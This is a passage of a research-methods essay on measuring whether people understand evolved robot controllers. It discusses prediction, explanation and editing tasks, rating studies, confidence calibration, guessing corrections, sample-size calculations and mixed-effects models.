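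The marking scheme also gave 0 to both wrong and blank answers, so the average scores don't show how common false beliefs were in either group. Several people with technical degrees saw the live plan and still misunderstood the robot. One thought it was trying to make a 3D map and might then throw something into a bucket.

People were unreliable judges of their own understanding. Online, 68 per cent of those who saw only the robot said they understood its objective, compared with 74 per cent of those who also saw the plan, although the second group scored nearly twice as high. In person, the figures were 50 and 89 per cent.

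### Software that answers "why" questions

A live plan shows which part of a controller is active, but people may also want to know why. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) describes software that answers questions of the form "Why A and not B?" about robots that run behaviour trees. In one example, a caregiver asks why a robot that leads memory exercises ended the exercise instead of repeating the sequence. The software answers that the user's frustration level was 0.8, and that the robot would have repeated the sequence if the level had been 0.7 or lower.

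While the robot runs, the software records the result of every node and every change in the variables that the tree uses. It also needs a dependency graph. Part of this graph follows from the rules for sequences and selectors, which determine when each node runs. For the rest, the researcher specifies which variables each node reads or changes and how the variables affect one another.

To answer a question, the software reconstructs the relevant moment from its records. It then changes one value at a time, recalculates everything that depends on that value, and checks whether B would have happened. If no single change leads to B, it tries changing two values together, then three, up to a set limit.

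Love and colleagues tested the software without participants. They ran a tree twice, with a different starting value for one variable, and asked the software to explain the first difference in behaviour. The answer counted as correct if its explanations included the variable they had changed. Behaviour differed in 687 of 1,800 comparisons with randomly generated trees, and the software found the right variable in all 687. It also did so in all 196 comparisons where behaviour differed on a 33-node tree for the memory exercise. Two language models given the same information found the variable between 6 and 53 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the prompt, though larger models might do better.

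These tests show that the software's explanations are correct when its graph is correct. They don't show that people understand the explanations, and Love and colleagues say that testing that will require user studies. The number of explanations is likely to make them harder to understand. For the memory exercise, the software returned nearly 10 per question on average and as many as 37. The number also affects how researchers mark people's answers, because a "why" question can have several correct answers and the reference list has to include them all.

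The method would need more work before it could explain the frisbee robots. It assumes that the same situation always leads to the same result, which rules out trees with random checks. The researcher would also have to describe how each movement changes what the robot's camera sees. Even then, the software could more easily explain why one robot turned right at a particular moment than why two robots keep the frisbee on course, which depends on how the robots affect each other.

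### Finding a fault, repairing it and adapting the controller

Engineers often want to understand a controller so that they can change it. Researchers can test this directly by asking people to find a fault, repair it or adapt the controller to a new condition. With the frisbee tree, they could do it like this:

| Task | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Find a fault | The researcher reduces the pull towards blue in rule B2 from 12.3 to 1. Participants watch robots turn away from a frisbee on their right and say which part of the tree is responsible. | Whether they name the right part, and how long they take |
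| Repair it | Participants change the tree so that the robots push the frisbee west again. | How much of the lost fitness they regain |
| Adapt the controller | Participants make the robots push the frisbee south instead of west. | How far south the frisbee moves |

The last task needs only a small edit. Replacing "east" with "north" in both lines of rule B1 should make the robots push south instead of west. A participant who thinks the robots push west because they search in anticlockwise circles would edit the wrong rule.

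A planted fault has to be in a part of the controller that affects the robot, so the researcher should first confirm in simulation that the fault changes the robot's behaviour. The fault should also be hard to spot without understanding the controller. If every other number in the tree is below 50, a 9,000 would stand out to anyone. Someone guessing at random has a one-in-nine chance of naming the faulty node in a nine-node tree, so each participant should look for several faults in different controllers.

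For repairs, a simple score is:

share regained = (fitness after repair − fitness with fault) ÷ (original fitness − fitness with fault)

If a fault reduces fitness from 0.27 to 0.07 and a participant's repair raises it to 0.22, the repair has recovered 75 per cent of the lost fitness. The researcher should run each edited controller many times from starting positions that the participant has not seen. Otherwise, the score may reflect luck, or an edit that works only in the situations the participant tried.

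Some people will know what to change but not how to write it. They can describe the edit in words for a researcher to enter, or use an editor that allows only valid trees. Partlan, Soto and colleagues (2022), in *EvolvingBehavior*, built a similar tool for video games. A designer draws a tree for a game character, lets evolution modify it and decides what to keep. In their initial experiment, they compared evolved trees for zombies with hand-designed and random ones, and left usability testing to future work.

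### Adapting an evolved tree to a real drone

Published examples of people editing evolved controllers mostly involve the researchers who produced them. In an early example, *Behaviour Trees for Evolutionary Robotics* (Scheper, Tijmons and colleagues, 2014) describes evolving a behaviour tree for the DelFly Explorer, a 20-gram drone with flapping wings and two small cameras. The drone had to find a window in a room and fly through it. The researchers reduced the best tree from 32 nodes to eight by removing redundant ones. In simulation, it succeeded from 88 per cent of 250 random starting positions, compared with 82 per cent for a larger tree the researchers designed by hand.

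The evolved tree makes the drone drift slightly to the right by default, turn sharply right near a wall and turn moderately left when it detects a window. The tree does not use the window's position in the camera image, so the left turn takes the drone through the window only if it starts from a suitable place, usually near the middle of the room.

Neither tree succeeded on the real drone at first. Scheper and colleagues initially focused on the last part of the flight and adjusted the trees without comparing the drone's movements with the simulation. This didn't work because wall avoidance determines where the drone begins its approach to the window. A person could therefore read the window branch correctly and still look for the problem in the wrong place.

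They then compared each part of the behaviour with the simulation and adjusted it separately:

| In simulation | In reality | Edit to the evolved tree |
|---|---|---|
| The drone avoids walls from about 4 m away in a room 8 m wide | The room is 5 m wide | Start avoiding walls at about 2.5 m |
| The window detector reaches the required certainty | It never does | Accept a lower certainty, but not so low that other places often trigger it |
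| The tightest turn has a radius of 1.25 m | The radius is 0.5 m | Make the turns wider |

Tuning the evolved tree took about three flights of three minutes each. The researchers had tuned the hand-designed tree in the same way. In 26 test flights with each tree after tuning, the evolved one succeeded 14 times (54 per cent) and the hand-designed one 12 times (46 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

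The improvement from no success to 14 successful flights is better evidence that the researchers understood the evolved tree well enough to adapt it. How much the notation helped is less clear. They didn't try to adapt a neural network, and rescaling a network's inputs and outputs might have had similar effects. But the tree's thresholds were visible, so they could see which numbers to change. The hand-designed tree took eight flights to tune, even though the researchers knew the purpose of every part. This may be because it was larger, but we can't tell from one pair of trees.

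### Two extra lines for a ball-in-cup program

Bosio and Mueller (2024), in *Synthesizing Interpretable Control Policies through Large Language Model Guided Search*, edited a Python program instead of a tree. A language model wrote about 10,000 candidate programs, with the best ones used as examples for later attempts. The simulated task was to move a cup to catch a ball on a string. The best program compares positions and speeds with fixed thresholds and sets a target position for the cup.

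Bosio and Mueller first simplified the program by removing checks that could never succeed, such as whether the cup was above 0.8 when it could only reach 0.25. They then watched the simulation and noticed that the ball often hit the side of the cup. To fix this, they added two lines to the original program to lower the cup's target height by 0.1 whenever the ball is more than 0.1 above the cup.

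They ran 10,000 episodes with each version, using the same random seed, and stopped an episode if the cup had not caught the ball within 15 seconds. Failures fell clearly, although they show the results only as charts, without exact numbers. With so many episodes, there is little doubt that the edit helped in simulation.

The edit is weaker evidence that they understood the program. The idea came from watching the ball, and the new lines adjust the program's output without changing any of its rules. Someone who knew only what the inputs and outputs meant could have written them, and could have added them just as easily to a neural network's output. A better test would be an edit that requires people to know how the existing rules work together, as with wall avoidance and the window on the drone.

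Bosio and Mueller claim that people can read and modify such programs. They suggest user studies to check this but did not run one. Guo and colleagues made the same claim about their lander program in 2026, also without a user study.

### Telling understanding from trial and error

People may find a successful edit by trying changes until one works. Suppose one in five random changes to a controller would meet the target. A person who tests ten random changes has an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one that works. Researchers can therefore limit the number of attempts and have a computer make the same number of random edits for comparison. If people do no better than the computer, their success is weak evidence that they understand the controller.

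Researchers can also ask people to predict the effect of an edit before they run it. The researchers should ask what the robot will do differently in particular situations and what will stay the same. A prediction like "The frisbee will move west faster" is not much use, because people usually expect their own edits to work.

For example, a participant might try to improve the frisbee tree by making B2's pull towards blue four times as strong. Before running the new version, they must predict how the robot will react to a frisbee in the right third of its view. The robot's heading would change only from about 15° to about 18° to the right, because the pull already outweighed the built-in left turn, but the participant might expect it to turn four times as sharply. If fitness rose despite that wrong prediction, the participant would have improved the controller without understanding why.

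Even experts may be only partly right about why their edits work. Bosio and Mueller say their extra lines lower the cup slightly when the ball is above it. But when the ball is falling fast, the printed program sets the cup's target height to 1, and the edit reduces this to 0.9. The cup can't rise above 0.25, so both targets drive it upwards. If this reading is right, the edit lowers the cup in some situations and not in others. If they had written down a prediction beforehand, we would know whether they expected this.

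A failed edit can still be evidence of understanding. A participant may correctly predict how the robot will move after the edit but misjudge what happens when it touches the frisbee. They should get credit for the prediction even though the edit did not improve fitness. Side effects are also worth asking about, since changes that help one robot may do little for a group, as Jones found after tuning the frisbee tree by hand.

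One objection to limiting attempts is that engineers use trial and error all the time. If a study claims that engineers can adapt a controller at work, it should give them a simulator and as many attempts as they would normally get. Researchers can then compare notations by how much time and how many simulations the engineers need. To measure what people can do both with and without the simulator in the same session, researchers can ask for a prediction and a first edit before letting them use it. If researchers save every version, they can see whether someone went straight to the right rule or changed one number after another until the robot improved.

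## What ratings and preferences can show

Prediction, explanation and editing tasks take time to write and mark, so many researchers instead ask people how clear something seems, or which of two things seems clearer. In *CausalXRL* (2026), for example, which concerns learned agents, participants rated their agreement with claims such as "The explanations helped you understand what the agents were doing". For one type of explanation the average was 4.63, apparently out of 5, and the paper concludes that participants found these explanations highly effective. The averages for this type are all multiples of one-eighth, allowing for rounding, so as few as eight people may have rated it.

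### What a rating measures

A rating records someone's impression of a controller. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) uses Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausible explanations, which seem right to users, and faithful ones, which reflect how the model actually works. The text of an evolved tree is faithful because the robot runs it, but a reader's interpretation of that text can be plausible and wrong. Someone who sees the evolved "stop" behaviour and assumes that the robot stops will probably rate the controller as very clear, even if it doesn't stop.

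Familiarity can raise a rating, since a programmer will feel comfortable with Python whatever the program does. Short controllers look manageable, and indentation and sensible names make code look orderly. These features often help people understand the controller too, so ratings have some value. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), people's ratings of how easy an explanation was to understand corresponded to how well they had understood the information it stated. They rated a picture of a model's decision boundaries as easy and a description of its architecture as hard.

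However, understanding an explanation is closer to reading a controller than to predicting what a robot will do. Most people would probably rate the nine-node frisbee tree as clearer than the original 134-node tree, and they would be right, but they might still mispredict how a lone robot running it would behave.

Researchers can measure how layout affects ratings by showing one group a controller as a diagram and another group the same controller as indented text. If the ratings differ but both groups make equally good predictions, people are rating the layout.

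### Nineteen experts and four Pong policies

In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) asked 19 machine learning practitioners to rate four policies for Pong, a video game in which each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The policies were learned rather than evolved, and each came from a different method.

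| Policy | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| Polynomials | Long weighted sums of positions from the last four observations, raised to powers and combined into a score for each action |
| Rule list | Two dense blocks of conditions with numerical thresholds |
| Weighted logic rules | Nine short rules about relations such as "above" and "close by" |
| Python program | About 20 lines of nested conditions |

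Participants rated each policy from 0 to 10 on four qualities. For "explainability", they judged whether they could tell how much each property, such as the paddle's height, matters to the decision. For "interpretability", they judged whether they could follow how the policy uses each property to select an action. "Trust" meant being able to check that the policy selects the right action for the right reasons, and "adjustment" meant being able to correct the policy easily. The Python program, which came from the researchers' own method, scored highest on all four. The logic rules came second. Kohler and colleagues show the scores only in a chart.

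Participants were asked to look at all four policies before answering, but the instructions included the sentence "You do not have to carefully read them". They needed only to understand the principle of each one. The ratings are therefore evidence of experts' first impressions of the policies. These have some value, because an expert put off by a page of thresholds may never start reading it. But the study can't show that anyone could follow the Python program, since participants could rate how well they could follow it without trying to.

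The program also has a flaw that makes its high trust rating hard to interpret. When the ball is towards the opponent's side, one branch moves the paddle up or down according to the opponent's height. This works in normal play because the opponent follows the ball almost perfectly. The program performs worse in a modified game where the opponent stands still after returning the ball, and Kohler and colleagues fixed this by replacing the opponent's height with the ball's. They don't report whether any participant noticed the problem. Asking participants to predict what the paddle would do if the opponent stopped moving would have shown whether they had.

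Even as first impressions, the ratings are weak evidence about notation. The program was short and written in Python, which practitioners use every day. It came last on the printed form, after the polynomials and the two blocks of rules, so it may have benefited from the contrast. Participants also had to give their names, and anyone who knew the researchers may have been generous. Kohler and colleagues call the study limited and recommend a more diverse group of users. That would help with the familiarity problem, but participants would still have to read the policies and answer questions about them to show that they understood them.

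### Letting users' choices steer evolution

Choosing the clearer of two formulas is easier than scoring each one, and people don't have to agree on what a score of 7 means. In *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2021) used such choices to guide genetic programming, which evolves formulas and programs. Their formulas predicted house prices and credit approval, so the study isn't evidence about controllers.

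The search looks for formulas that have a low error and a high interpretability score. A neural network calculates the score from six features:

- the size of the formula
- the number of operations
- the number of operations other than basic arithmetic
- the longest chain of such operations applied to one another
- the number of constants
- the number of different variables

While evolution runs, the user sees two of the formulas it has produced and clicks on the more interpretable one. The network learns from each click by reducing this quantity:

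loss = l × (score of the first formula − score of the second)

Here l is −1 if the user chose the first formula and 1 if they chose the second. Suppose the network scores the first formula 0.2 and the second 0.5, but the user chooses the first. The loss is −1 × (0.2 − 0.5) = 0.3. Training reduces this loss by raising the first score relative to the second. Evolution then uses the updated network.

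To make good use of each click, the system presents the formulas whose scores are most uncertain. It measures uncertainty by scoring every formula ten times, each time switching off about a quarter of the network's hidden units at random, and checking how widely the ten scores spread. Before the first click, the network trains on estimates from an older interpretability measure so that its initial scores aren't random.

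Sixty-one engineering students completed 49 runs on house prices and 45 on credit. Each run took about ten minutes. The students then compared formulas from their own run with equally accurate ones from runs guided by size alone or by the older measure, without knowing which were which. For simple formulas, it made little difference which measure had guided the search. For more complex ones, students preferred the formulas from their own run in three of four comparisons, by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. In the fourth, they preferred formulas from the size-guided runs by about 7 points.

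To find out how much people differed, Virgolin and colleagues had every student's network rank about 9,000 formulas. They compared the rankings using a measure that is 0 for identical orders, 1 on average for unrelated ones and 1.5 for reversed ones. Two students' networks differed by about 0.13 on average, though some pairs differed much more. The average difference between a student's network and a ranking by size was 0.25.

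The average probably overstates how much people agree, because all the networks started from the same older measure and used the same six features. The screen also showed each formula's size, which gave everyone the same easy cue. But some of the large disagreements may come from students who clicked carelessly or only a few times.

All six features describe a formula's form, so the network can't learn whether people understand what a formula does. One of the published house-price formulas, x₁₂ − max(x₁₂, x₅), is short and looks simple, but it equals zero whenever x₁₂ is larger than x₅, so it predicts the same price for every such district. A student might easily choose it as the clearer formula without noticing this. Nobody had to calculate a value or say how the prediction would change, and even in the final comparison people only chose which formula seemed more interpretable.

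### What happened with simulated users and with real ones

In *An Analysis of the Ingredients for Learning Interpretable Symbolic Regression Models*, Nadizar, Rovito and colleagues (2024) replaced the six features with more general ones so that the method could also work on other kinds of evolved programs. They first tested the method on simulated users, which are programs that choose between formulas according to a fixed rule. One rule is to always choose the smaller formula. The most complicated rule penalizes every symbol by an amount that depends on its exact position.

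The network learned the size rule easily, but the complicated rules needed more answers and more detailed features. It took 200 to 400 answers before asking about the formulas for which its predictions were least certain worked better than asking about random ones. The search worked about equally well whether a simulated user answered at a steady pace, slowly at first or slowly towards the end. Different rules usually led to formulas of different accuracy, so a user's taste can affect how accurate the result is.

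The method failed with 42 real students, who in blind comparisons tended to prefer formulas from runs that had not used their answers. They gave barely 50 answers per run, about one every 12 seconds, and the network often predicted their choices wrongly. Nadizar and colleagues point out that participants in 2021 gave about 100 answers and that the older features were fewer and better suited to formulas. They also report that students who gave many answers preferred formulas from runs that had used their answers. But the study did not assign students to answer more or less often, so those who answered more may have been more interested or consistent to begin with.

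The simulations couldn't have predicted this, because they don't model users getting bored or changing their minds. They also can't show that preferences reflect understanding, because each simulated user's rule defines what counts as interpretable. Nadizar and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may not capture any true notion of interpretability.

They suggest that the same method could evolve control policies if a simulator supplied the fitness. For a robot, the method would probably produce controllers that users like the look of. Researchers would then have to test whether those users predict the robot's behavior any better.

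### Why people overrate their understanding

Rozenblit and Keil found that people think they know how bicycles and zippers work but become much less confident once they have to explain them in detail. Psychologists call this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, describes it alongside research on learners who misjudge how much they have learned.

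People also overestimate how well they understand models. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a study by Chromik and colleagues in which people felt they understood a system after seeing its explanations but predicted its decisions in new cases poorly. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, reports that people consistently lower their ratings of their own understanding once they have to apply it. Researchers can check for this by asking people to rate their understanding both before and after the prediction questions.

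Ratings can also miss a real improvement. The survey mentions explanations of a model's inner workings that helped people answer questions without significantly changing how well they thought they understood. The live plan in the online experiment by Wortham and colleagues had a similar effect.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, compared confidence with accuracy. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. One hundred people saw a game state with an explanation of the agent's behaviour, chose which of the four goals it had, and rated their confidence. Random guessing would be correct 25 per cent of the time.

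| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% |
| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| Image highlighting what most influenced the next action | 22.5% |

The 34.9 per cent is largely due to the agent whose goal was to lose a life, because people could recognise it by its negative rewards.

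People's more confident answers were more often right when they saw the video, but less often right when they read the description of the next action. A single action reveals little about an agent's goal, but a sentence describing it is easy to understand, and people may have mistaken this ease for knowledge of the goal. People's overall ratings of how easy the task was and how well they understood each explanation did not correlate with their accuracy, so these ratings alone could not have shown which explanations worked.

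### Comparing confidence with accuracy

Towers and colleagues used a five-point scale from "very unconfident" to "very confident". Such a scale can show whether accuracy rises with confidence, but not exactly how overconfident people are, because "confident" doesn't correspond to a particular chance of being right. Researchers can instead ask for a percentage with every prediction. With four options, the scale should run from 25 per cent for a random guess to 100 per cent for certainty.

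Suppose a group gives 50 answers about the frisbee robots (the numbers are invented):

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 | 4 | 40% | 0 points |
| 70% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 15 points |
| 90% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 30 points |
| All answers | 50 | 27 | 54% | 18 points |

Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy. Average confidence here is (10 × 40 + 20 × 70 + 20 × 90) ÷ 50 = 72 per cent, 18 points above accuracy. The 90 per cent row matters most to an operator, who will probably act without checking when they feel this sure and would be wrong four times in ten.

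Researchers should calculate overconfidence separately for each type of situation, because an overall figure can hide serious errors. Suppose people answer 30 questions about ordinary situations with 75 per cent confidence and get 27 right. They then answer ten questions about situations in which the robot acts against its goal, with 85 per cent confidence, and get four right. Their average confidence and accuracy are both 77.5 per cent, so they seem perfectly calibrated overall. Yet they are overconfident by 45 points in the second group, where a wrong prediction is most likely to do damage.

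Researchers should compare groups only on the same questions, since a test full of misleading situations will make almost anyone look overconfident. To detect overconfidence, they also have to keep confidence and correctness separate, unlike a survey on formulas that combined the two into a single score.

### When to use ratings

Ratings are the right measure when the claim is about people's opinions. For example, a company that wants its engineers to maintain evolved trees needs to know whether they are willing to, because engineers who understand a tree but dislike it may replace it with their own code. Researchers should ask the people who will do the work, after they have used the controller for a while.

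People can also report how much effort a task took. Two groups may predict a robot's behavior equally well even though one found the task exhausting, which would matter to an operator on an eight-hour shift. Researchers can also record the time taken, but a person may work quickly and still find the task a strain.

Preferences are also useful for choosing between controllers that people have already shown they understand. Suppose the required prediction score is 80 per cent, and people score 84 per cent with controller A, 82 with B and 61 with C. Researchers should rule out C even if most people like it best, and let users choose between A and B. If both perform the task well enough, each engineer can use the one they prefer, so differences in taste do little harm at this stage.

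## Scoring the answers and deciding how many people and controllers are needed

Someone who guesses at random on a test with four options will still get about a quarter of the answers right. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, explains the usual correction, which assumes that people either know an answer or pick any of the options at random. With four options, guessing produces one right answer for every three wrong ones, so the correction takes away one point for every three wrong answers:

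corrected score = right − wrong ÷ (number of options − 1)

On a test of 100 questions, 60 right answers give a score of 60 − 40 ÷ 3, or about 47 per cent, and 75 right answers give 75 − 25 ÷ 3, or about 67 per cent.

The assumption is crude. In one of Frary's examples, someone knows none of the answers to 15 questions but can rule out one wrong option each time. Guessing among the other three should give five right answers, for a corrected score of 1⅔ instead of zero. But the wrong options in a good prediction test match common misreadings of the controller, so people who misread it may do worse than guessers. With ten right answers out of 100, the corrected score is −20. Researchers should report a negative score as it is, because it suggests that people share a mistaken idea of what the robot does.

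If everyone answers every question, the correction only rescales the scores and can't change which group did better. It still helps in judging how much people know and in combining questions with different numbers of options. Participants should be told beforehand to answer every question. Frary points out that cautious people otherwise skip questions they know something about, which lowers their scores.

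The correction also doesn't account for answers people can get right by common sense. If people given only a description of the robot and its task score 45 per cent, 45 is a better baseline than 25.

### Reporting time together with accuracy

A reader who needs two minutes to trace a tree may be right more often than someone who answers at a glance, so accuracy alone gives an incomplete picture. Psychologists sometimes combine the two measures. The oldest combination, which *On the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures when Speed-Accuracy Trade-off is Present* describes, is the inverse efficiency score:

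inverse efficiency = average time for right answers ÷ proportion of answers that are right

A lower score is better. A careful participant who takes 18 seconds per question and gets 90 per cent right scores 20 seconds. Someone who clicks at random after three seconds and gets 25 per cent right scores 12 seconds, and so appears to do better. *Further Tests of the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures in Task Switching* objects that nobody can tell whether speed and accuracy influence the result equally.

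The balanced integration score addresses this objection. *Examining the effects of passive and active strategies on behavior* explains that the score converts accuracy and time to a common scale, based on how far each lies from the average, and subtracts time from accuracy. This weights accuracy and speed equally, which is seldom right for a robot. An operator who has 20 seconds to step in gains little by answering in five seconds instead of ten, but loses a lot by being wrong.

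Researchers should therefore report accuracy, the median time for right answers, and the percentage of questions that people answered correctly within the time the claim allows. Suppose a group with a tree gets 75 per cent right with a median of 24 seconds, while a group with only video gets 60 per cent right with a median of eight seconds. Within 20 seconds, the tree group has answered 30 per cent of the questions correctly and the video group 57 per cent. The tree would help an engineer who has time to study it, but it would hinder an operator who has to answer within 20 seconds.

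### How many people

Suppose researchers expect 60 per cent correct answers from one group and 75 per cent from another. Before recruiting anyone, they have to choose two probabilities. The *significance level*, usually 5 per cent, is the chance of reporting a difference when there is none. *Power*, usually 80 per cent, is the chance of detecting the difference if it is as large as they expect. If all the answers are *independent*, meaning that one answer being right makes no other answer more or less likely to be right, each group needs:

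answers = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the expected proportions of right answers, 0.60 and 0.75. The number 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. Each p(1 − p) is the variance of an answer scored right or wrong. The result is 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.0225, or about 149 answers per group.

Twelve answers from one person are not independent, because someone who understands the controller will tend to get most of them right. The *within-person correlation* measures this tendency. It is 0 if two answers by the same person are no more alike than answers by different people, and 1 if each person gets everything right or everything wrong. It raises the number of answers needed by a factor known as the *design effect*:

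design effect = 1 + (answers per person − 1) × within-person correlation

With 12 answers per person and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 11 × 0.1 = 2.1. Each group then needs 149 × 2.1, or about 313 answers, from 27 people.

| Answers per person | Design effect | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | about 149 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 38 |
| 12 | 2.1 | 27 |
| 24 | 3.3 | 21 |
| 48 | 5.7 | 18 |

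Going from 12 questions to 48 reduces the number of people needed by only nine per group, and by the end participants may be tired or may have learned from the test. A wrong guess about the correlation has a larger effect. If it is 0.3 instead of 0.1, the number of people needed rises from 27 to 54, so researchers should estimate it in a pilot study. Detecting small differences also takes many people. Distinguishing 70 from 75 per cent would take about 220 per group.

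For reaction-time experiments, Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition, for example 40 people who each respond to 40 words. Prediction tests measure something else and may look for much larger differences, so this figure is not a target for them. But Brysbaert and Stevens reached it by treating the words, as well as the people, as a sample, a step the calculation above leaves out.

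### Why controllers are a sample too

Twenty-seven people per group may be enough for a claim about the controllers in the study, but a claim about evolved trees in general also has to account for the chance involved in which trees the researchers got.

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) describe the same problem in psychology in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*. A researcher who tests people's memory for a list of words usually wants to draw a conclusion about words in general. The common analysis averages each person's results over the whole list, so it accounts for differences between people but not for the choice of words. Judd and colleagues warn that this seriously raises the risk of reporting differences that would not appear with another set of words.

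An invented example shows how large the problem could be for controllers. Suppose trees and networks are equally easy to predict on average, but individual controllers of each kind vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If researchers pick one tree and one network at random, the two will differ by at least 14 points about a third of the time. With 1,000 people per group, the researchers would measure that gap precisely, find it statistically significant, and wrongly attribute it to the notation.

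Adding controllers can solve this problem, unlike adding people. The next table uses the same invented standard deviation and expected difference of 15 points, for a study in which each person studies one controller and answers 12 questions, again with a correlation of 0.1.

| Controllers per notation | People per group for 80% power (approximate) |
|---|---|
| 5 | No number is enough; power stays below about 55% |
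| 10 | 135 |
| 15 | 60 |
| 20 | 45 |

Each controller should come from a separate run, since trees from the same run may share ancestors and resemble each other. Jones got 20 usable runs with the frisbee robots, so that many is realistic for some systems. The comparison of Pong policies included only one policy per method, so even with thousands of raters, it would have supported a claim about those four policies but not about the methods that produced them.

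Using one controller per method also leaves it unclear why people did better with one of them. People may predict a tree's behavior better than a network's only because the robot with the tree happens to drive more slowly. *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (Wells and Windschitl, 1999) argues that using too few materials threatens conclusions about causes as well as generalization.

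Adding controllers doesn't help if all those of one type share the same quirk. If every tree in a study drives slowly and every network drives fast, even 20 of each won't show whether speed or notation affected people's answers. The methods blog Data Colada criticizes earlier advice for focusing on the number of materials and paying little attention to how researchers choose them. Researchers should therefore record features such as speed for every controller and check whether the trees and networks overlap on them.

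### A model with people, controllers and questions

A mixed model can take all these sources of variation into account in one analysis. It combines *fixed effects*, such as the difference between two notations, with *random effects*, which describe how much the sampled people, controllers and questions vary. In words, the chance of a right answer depends on the notation, on how good this person is at such questions, on how predictable this controller is and on how easy this question is. As a formula:

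ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × notation + person + controller + question

The probability of a right answer is p, and the odds are p ÷ (1 − p). Modelling the logarithm of the odds keeps p between 0 and 1. If "notation" is ½ for a tree and −½ for a network, b₁ is the difference in log odds between the two. Suppose a typical person, answering a typical question about a typical controller, has a 75 per cent chance of being right with a tree and 60 per cent with a network. The odds are then 3 and 1.5, so b₁ is ln(3 ÷ 1.5), or about 0.69, and b₀, the midpoint of the two log odds, is about 0.75.

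The last three terms are offsets that average zero. Suppose an able participant (+0.4) answers a slightly hard question (−0.2) about an unusually confusing tree (−0.6). The total is 0.75 + 0.35 + 0.4 − 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.7, which gives a 67 per cent chance of a right answer. The model estimates how much each kind of offset varies. If controllers vary a lot and the study has few of them, the estimate of b₁ rightly becomes less certain.

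To fit the model, researchers put each answer on its own row, with the person, controller, question and notation in separate columns. In the lme4 package for the statistics program R, the formula is:

`correct ~ notation + (1 | person) + (1 | controller) + (1 | question)`

Comparing text plus video with video alone requires one more term, a *random slope*, which lets the effect of the text differ between controllers. Both groups see the same controllers, and the text may help a lot with one and hardly at all with another. Without the random slope, the analysis would again exaggerate how well the result applies to controllers outside the study.

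Software can't always fit the full model. *Word superiority and sentence superiority effects in post-cued letter-in-string identification*, a reading experiment with 64 participants, used a model of this type but had to leave out random slopes for the items people read. Researchers should decide in advance which terms they would drop, and keep the controller terms for as long as possible. With only one controller per notation, no model can separate the effects of notation and controller. With three or four, the estimate of how much controllers vary is unreliable, and it is more honest to report each controller's results separately and limit the claim to those controllers.

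Running one analysis across people and another across questions, a common shortcut, doesn't keep false positives at the intended rate. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* makes this point about the same problem in brain imaging.

### Comparing scores across the three levels

Questions about the next command, one robot's path and the outcome for the group need separate scores. These invented results show why:

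| Correct answers (invented) | Description only | Video | Text and video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next command | 35% | 48% | 88% |
| One robot's path | 38% | 61% | 63% |
| Group outcome | 41% | 52% | 50% |
| Average | 38% | 54% | 67% |

Average scores are 13 points higher with the text, but nearly all of the improvement comes from questions about the next command, which people can answer by looking up the rule and applying it. With the text, people predict the robot's path and the group outcome about as well as they do from video alone. The test therefore provides no evidence that reading this controller helps people understand it, even though they can read it.

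Before reaching that conclusion, researchers have to rule out that the path questions are too hard or badly worded. They can give the same questions to someone who has analysed the controller thoroughly, or to people with a plain-English explanation of what the robot does. If those people get 90 per cent right, the questions are answerable and readers are not getting what they need from the text. Scores on a hand-written tree in the same notation would also help.

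A small difference between groups also doesn't prove that the text has no effect. With 27 people per group and 12 questions at each level, the 2-point difference in path scores has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from a 9-point loss to a 13-point improvement. If the researchers instead split 12 questions across all three levels, the margin grows to about 15 points. They should decide beforehand what improvement would be too small to matter. For a margin of 5 points at each level, they would need roughly 130 people per group, and more to draw conclusions about controllers in general.

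The opposite pattern, with low scores on the next command and high scores on the path, suggests that people learned from watching the robot rather than from the notation.

### Ceiling effects, learning and unequal fitness

If the questions are so easy that everyone scores around 95 per cent, a group that understands the controller better has little room to score higher, and the study can miss a real difference. Many perfect scores are a sign of this *ceiling effect*. At 95 per cent accuracy, more than half of the participants would get all 12 questions right. Scores near 25 per cent in every group can also hide a real difference. A pilot study reveals both problems, and researchers can then add or remove difficult situations, such as those in which the robot is about to switch rules.

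People may also learn from the test itself. A question that mentions a robot curving left until it sees the frisbee reveals part of how the robot searches, even if participants aren't told the right answer. If everyone gets the questions in the same order, researchers can't tell learning from differences in question difficulty. They should shuffle the order for each person and plot accuracy by position. If scores rise from 55 per cent on the first three questions to 75 per cent on the last three, the overall average doesn't describe what people knew at either the start or the end. Learning can also hide a difference between groups if the video group catches up during the test.

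*How Many Participants?* describes an analysis which found that about 20 people with ten trials each, or eight people with 50 trials each, were enough to detect a large effect on reaction times. The analysts drew the trials at random from a longer experiment, so the analysis ignored any practice effects. If researchers use such figures to plan a long test, the later answers may reflect practice.

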